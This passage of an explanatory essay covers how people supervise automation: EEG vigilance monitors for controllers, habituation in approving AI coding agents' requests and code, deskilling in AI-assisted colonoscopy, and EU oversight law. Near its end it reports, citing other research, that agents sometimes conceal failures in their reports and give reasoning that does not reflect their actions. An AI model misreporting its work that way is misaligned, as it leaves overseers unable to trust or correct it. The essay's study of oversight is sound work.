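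Movement is a separate problem because muscles in the face, jaw and neck produce voltages that overlap with beta, and working controllers talk on the radio for much of their shift. Extra beta raises the engagement index, so a restless or talkative supervisor could get a high score while paying little attention. Software can discard the worst stretches of the recording, but it then has no information about those periods.

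Dry electrodes would be quicker to fit than gel electrodes. According to Aich and colleagues, they give noisier recordings, especially of theta and slower rhythms, and sweat gradually changes their contact with the skin. The effect of sweat could be mistaken for a decline in vigilance, which also builds up over a shift. None of the 34 studies had tried dry electrodes on air traffic control tasks.

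### One signal, several causes

Even if losing vigilance reliably raises theta, a person with high theta may not have lost vigilance, because mental effort raises theta too. Inferring a mental state from a brain signal is called reverse inference, and its reliability depends on how specific the signal is to that state.

*Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, by Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, reports that in real flights the engagement index also responded when pilots became so absorbed in one task that they failed to hear an alarm. A system that aims only to keep engagement high could therefore rate pilots like those on Flight 401 as suitably engaged, even though they were absorbed in a faulty light while their aircraft descended.

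Stephens and colleagues note that people disengage both when a task demands too little and when it demands more than they can manage. The VAC responds to a low score by adding work, which would be the wrong response for an overwhelmed controller, who needs less to do. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a related system, tested with 12 student controllers, that added automation when their EEG indicated a high workload. A working control room would need both kinds of adjustment, but Aich and colleagues conclude that current monitoring systems cannot reliably tell underload from overload.

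Information about the situation could reduce the ambiguity. For example, a low score when three aircraft are on the screen probably does not mean overload. The system would then rely partly on the traffic display rather than the EEG, and designers would have to show how much the EEG adds.

### Most alarms can be false even with a good detector

Suppose a supervisor is out of the loop 5 per cent of the time. A detector is 90 per cent sensitive, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the moments when the supervisor is out of the loop. It is also 90 per cent specific, meaning that it correctly stays silent in 90 per cent of the other moments. Out of 1,000 moments:

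| The supervisor's state | Moments | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| In the loop | 950 | 95 | 855 |

The share of alarms that are right is

45 ÷ (45 + 95) = 0.32

so about 32 per cent are right and 68 per cent are false. The detector is good, but the supervisor is in the loop so much of the time that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. For nine in ten alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 moments, which means a specificity of about 99.5 per cent. The 56 per cent accurate eye-movement classifier described earlier is very far from this.

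This detector is 90 per cent accurate, but a device that never raised an alarm would be 95 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone does not show how well a detector works. Most of the modelling studies that Aich and colleagues reviewed, including the VAC study, report neither sensitivity nor a false-alarm rate.

If the VAC were as accurate as this imaginary detector and checked every five minutes, it would make 72 checks in a six-hour shift. It would report low vigilance about ten times and be wrong about seven of them. The effect of these false alarms would depend on how the system responds. Giving an alert controller a few more aircraft to handle for five minutes may do no harm, but a siren or a call to the supervisor would soon lead people to ignore the system. Stephens and colleagues cite earlier warnings that unnecessary interventions can have negative consequences for operators. Frequently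 shifting tasks between the controller and the automation could also confuse controllers about the current mode.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how broadly designers define the state. The VAC classified controllers as below its threshold 60 per cent of the time when automation stayed at a high level. If controllers really were in the state that often, 93 per cent of the same hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct. But if professionals spend more than half of an uneventful session in a state, that state cannot by itself be an emergency. Dangerous lapses would make up only a small part of that time, and the system could not pick them out.

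Combining several readings before acting can remove false alarms caused by random noise. It does not help when a person's ordinary EEG resembles the pattern for low vigilance, because the same error will recur at every reading. It also takes time. The VAC already waited up to five minutes before it responded, while the crew of Flight 447 lost control of their aircraft in about one minute.

### From the simulator to the control room

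Aich and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found no predictive model of vigilance validated on live operational data, although four of the studies collected data during real or realistic shifts. The review did not search two major engineering databases, so it may have missed some work, but a successful trial in a working control centre would probably have attracted wider notice.

The review proposes four minimum requirements for a usable system. Researchers should test it on people it was not trained on, test it during real shifts, report its sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and specify what happens after it detects a problem. The VAC and the workload system meet only the last requirement, and no study meets all four. Simulators leave out pressures that could change the signals, such as responsibility for real passengers and tiredness that builds up over several days and nights of work.

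Controllers would also have to agree to use such a system, and their agreement would mean less if they could lose their jobs for refusing. Aich and colleagues call for rules on consent and on the handling of data, including the personal baselines a system would have to store between shifts. They also point out that a lapse in vigilance currently leaves no evidence for accident investigators. A continuous EEG record might provide some, which would make it valuable to investigators and employers but threatening to a controller whose licence is at stake.

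People who work with such a system may learn to influence it. Stephens and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received feedback on their engagement index and learned to identify which of six levels they were at, with 70 per cent accuracy. They then kept the index within a narrower range, needed fewer changes of automation and performed better. This skill could be useful to a supervisor, but it could also allow a controller who dislikes the extra work to keep the index high without watching the traffic.

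## Supervising AI agents and AI diagnosis

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by reading files, running commands and writing code. A programmer who gives an agent a task may see only part of what it does, whereas air traffic controllers can see every aircraft that their software directs. Many doctors also supervise AI, usually a narrower kind that marks suspicious areas in an image. Both programmers and doctors have to catch mistakes in work they did not do.

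### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers can check an agent at two stages. While it works, it may stop to ask permission before an action such as deleting files. When it finishes, it usually submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. A reviewer can comment on the changes, ask for corrections, or approve them to be merged into the project.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe and an attentive person would approve them too. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent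 to stop asking about typed system commands.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

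The decline looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the automatic check missed, so adding people like them as a second safeguard would have helped very little.

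Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20 per cent of sessions among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. The experienced users had moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop). The figures do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

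### Reviewing finished code

Data on pull requests come mostly from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. The programmer who started the agent may still have read the code without leaving a comment. Because projects differ in how much they review, the paper's counts for projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and humans give a fairer comparison.

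| Review of the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People therefore took part in reviewing agents' code about as often as human-written code, but more of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error. These instructions made up about 26 per cent of their comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 2 per cent on human-written ones. The remaining comments include detailed criticism and messages as short as "thanks".

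Studies disagree about whether scrutiny is falling. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of the reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

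Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. That argument is weak because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and checking a more reliable system less often can be rational, as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure whether their code improved.

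Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, close to the rate for human-written code. Both findings could be true if projects began to require more reviews while reviewers put less effort into each one.

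The result also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests were examined only by the programmer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human-written code if that programmer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the programmer counts as the author.

Other evidence suggests that people don't simply accept agents' code without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones but were merged faster. The extra discussion could mean closer scrutiny or worse code.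 *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 54.9 per cent of merged agent pull requests were accepted without changes, a rate similar to that for human-written ones.

None of these figures measures how many faults reviewers missed. The experiment with a planted command did measure misses, but its participants were making quick permission decisions rather than reading finished code.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

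Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires, as people get less practice at the work, stop thinking critically about it and lose track of what the agent is doing. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI. The paper adds that a programmer is usually both the agent's user and its supervisor, and so has to get the job done while looking for reasons to stop the agent.

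The paper reviews other research and reports no new data. Its most direct evidence comes from studies and personal accounts of programmers who work with agents. Experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others said they grew tired of approving requests. This is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but it does not show that their ability to check code has declined. For evidence of such a decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research in other settings, including the studies of endoscopy and essay writing discussed below.

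They also propose a feedback loop. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will become even less likely to check carefully. Each step is plausible, and they cite research in which users preferred and trusted overly agreeable models. But they cite no measurement of the whole loop, so it remains a hypothesis.

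Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. The objection has some support, because the experienced users who interrupted more often seem to have found a way to supervise without approving every step.

Planting known errors in an agent's work is the easiest of their proposed remedies to connect with earlier experiments. A company can use planted errors to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, without waiting for a real failure. They might also keep reviewers looking, since people in Parasuraman's experiment monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. Unlike an airline, a software company can plant errors safely if it removes them before the code runs.

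Changes in a reviewer's behaviour might also give a warning. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes a program that looks for habituation in the wording of reviews. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.74. If the two shares were equal, about one flag in four would be wrong. The program needs no electrodes, but a change in how someone writes may not mean that they are missing more faults.

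### Finding polyps after working with AI

Medical researchers have tested more directly whether people get worse at a job after AI has helped them do it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of doctors' performance is their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

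*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, colonoscopies were done with or without AI depending on the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

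The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Every centre introduced the AI, so the study had no comparison group without it. In January 2022, Poland also suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking for adenomas.

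The patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than the doctors had found unaided before. An earlier trial found that this system raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same here, detection without it in similar patients should have been about

25.3 ÷ 1.2 = 21 per cent

which is close to the 22.4 per cent observed. The figures therefore fit a change in patients. They also fit doctors who had become less vigilant and regained only part of their performance when the AI was on.

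Even if the AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use this experience to argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed for other reasons, but it is equally a reason to doubt that they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. A change in attention seems more likely. In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other parts of the examination. In their reply, three of the original researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating.

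A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
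|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, inexperienced doctors did better with AI but returned to roughly their earlier level without it. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. They may still have lost some skill, because the confidence interval for their group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The AI also did not improve their results, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial used a different AI system and a different measure from the Polish study, and together the two studies do not prove a lasting loss of skill.

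### When the advice is wrong

Both studies tested doctors after the AI had been switched off, much like a pilot returning to manual flying. A supervisor must also notice errors while the system is still running. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, covers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

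The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 to 46 per cent. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the cases with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have got right alone.

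*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. Following such recommendations is a commission error, a form of automation bias.

The problem may not be limited to advice from machines. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which physicians performed about 40 per cent worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague.

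Shin's own experiments concern a different danger, that the AI leaves something out. Shin gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. The models reported nearly all the life-threatening findings when asked for all significant findings, but between 8 and 53 per cent of them when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A doctor who checked only the report would not notice the omission, because the missing finding would be visible only in the original case. The models tested were not the newest, and results varied greatly between them.

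### How far the comparison with cockpits goes

Answering permission requests resembles monitoring an autopilot in the ways that matter most for complacency. Dangerous requests are rare, nearly every approval turns out well, and the person reacts to a decision the machine has already made. Reviewing pull requests is less similar, because Yu's reviewers approved only about a third of the code they reviewed and so had frequent reminders that agents make mistakes.

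The clearest difference from flying is how much time the supervisor has. The crew of Flight 447 lost control within about a minute, whereas an agent that needs permission to run a command can wait until the programmer has read it properly. The same person or someone else can also check code and mammograms again later, though catching an error then may not help if the agent has already deleted a database. Colonoscopy is closer to flying, because the doctor has to notice a growth while the camera is passing it.

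Unlike most autopilots, an AI agent can also explain its actions, which could give supervisors the understanding that Endsley and Kiris's volunteers lacked. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. In medicine, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Supervisors therefore have to check the reasons as well as the result.

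The volume of output may be the most serious difference. A pilot watches a limited set of instruments, but agents can write more than anyone can read. Suppose a careful reviewer can read 300 lines of code an hour, and five agents each produce 2,000 lines a day. Reading everything would take

5 × 2,000 ÷ 300 = 33 hours

for each day's work. Even a perfectly alert reviewer would have to skip most of it. Measures that keep people awake and attentive would not solve this problem. The reviewer needs less code to check, or a reliable way of choosing which parts to read.

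### EEG recordings of people using language models

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is the best-known brain study of language-model users. They recorded EEG from 54 people writing short essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no help. The researchers measured connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly activity at one electrode is related to activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

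Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than people who had practised writing unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a lasting disadvantage from having relied on the tool. However, the comparison group had practised the task three times, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study. Lack of practice could explain the difference, as it could explain the slow decisions in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

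Stanković and colleagues published a comment criticising the study's small sample, EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and the difficulty of reproducing its results. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret. People who write unaided type more and compose more sentences, so their brain activity should differ, and lower activity during an easier task is not a sign of damage.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites the EEG result in support of its claim that using AI weakens the ability to oversee it, but the result is at most indirect support because the study did not measure supervision. Participants had to produce an essay and were not responsible for catching the model's errors, and the researchers did not plant any. The failure to quote is the closest evidence because it suggests that people can submit text without taking it in, but someone can also check a paragraph properly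 and then forget its wording.

Roeder's EEG experiment with a simulated AI did not measure supervision either, since participants could not tell whether they or the AI was wrong. Researchers could measure it by planting errors in an agent's permission requests and comparing brain activity before the errors people caught with activity before the ones they missed. Permission requests would suit EEG because each appears at a definite moment. But if dangerous requests were rare, as autopilot failures are, there would be too few to average. An EEG warning would also have to work better than the approval records and planted errors that software companies can already use.

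### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. The article specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

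These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including many medical devices. The later date will probably apply to polyp-detection software. An ordinary coding agent is generally not a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not cover most of the code review described above.

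The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Its requirement about automation bias also relies heavily on overseers' awareness, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. They also point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. If an organisation adds a person who approves everything, the people affected may therefore lose some legal protection without getting better decisions.
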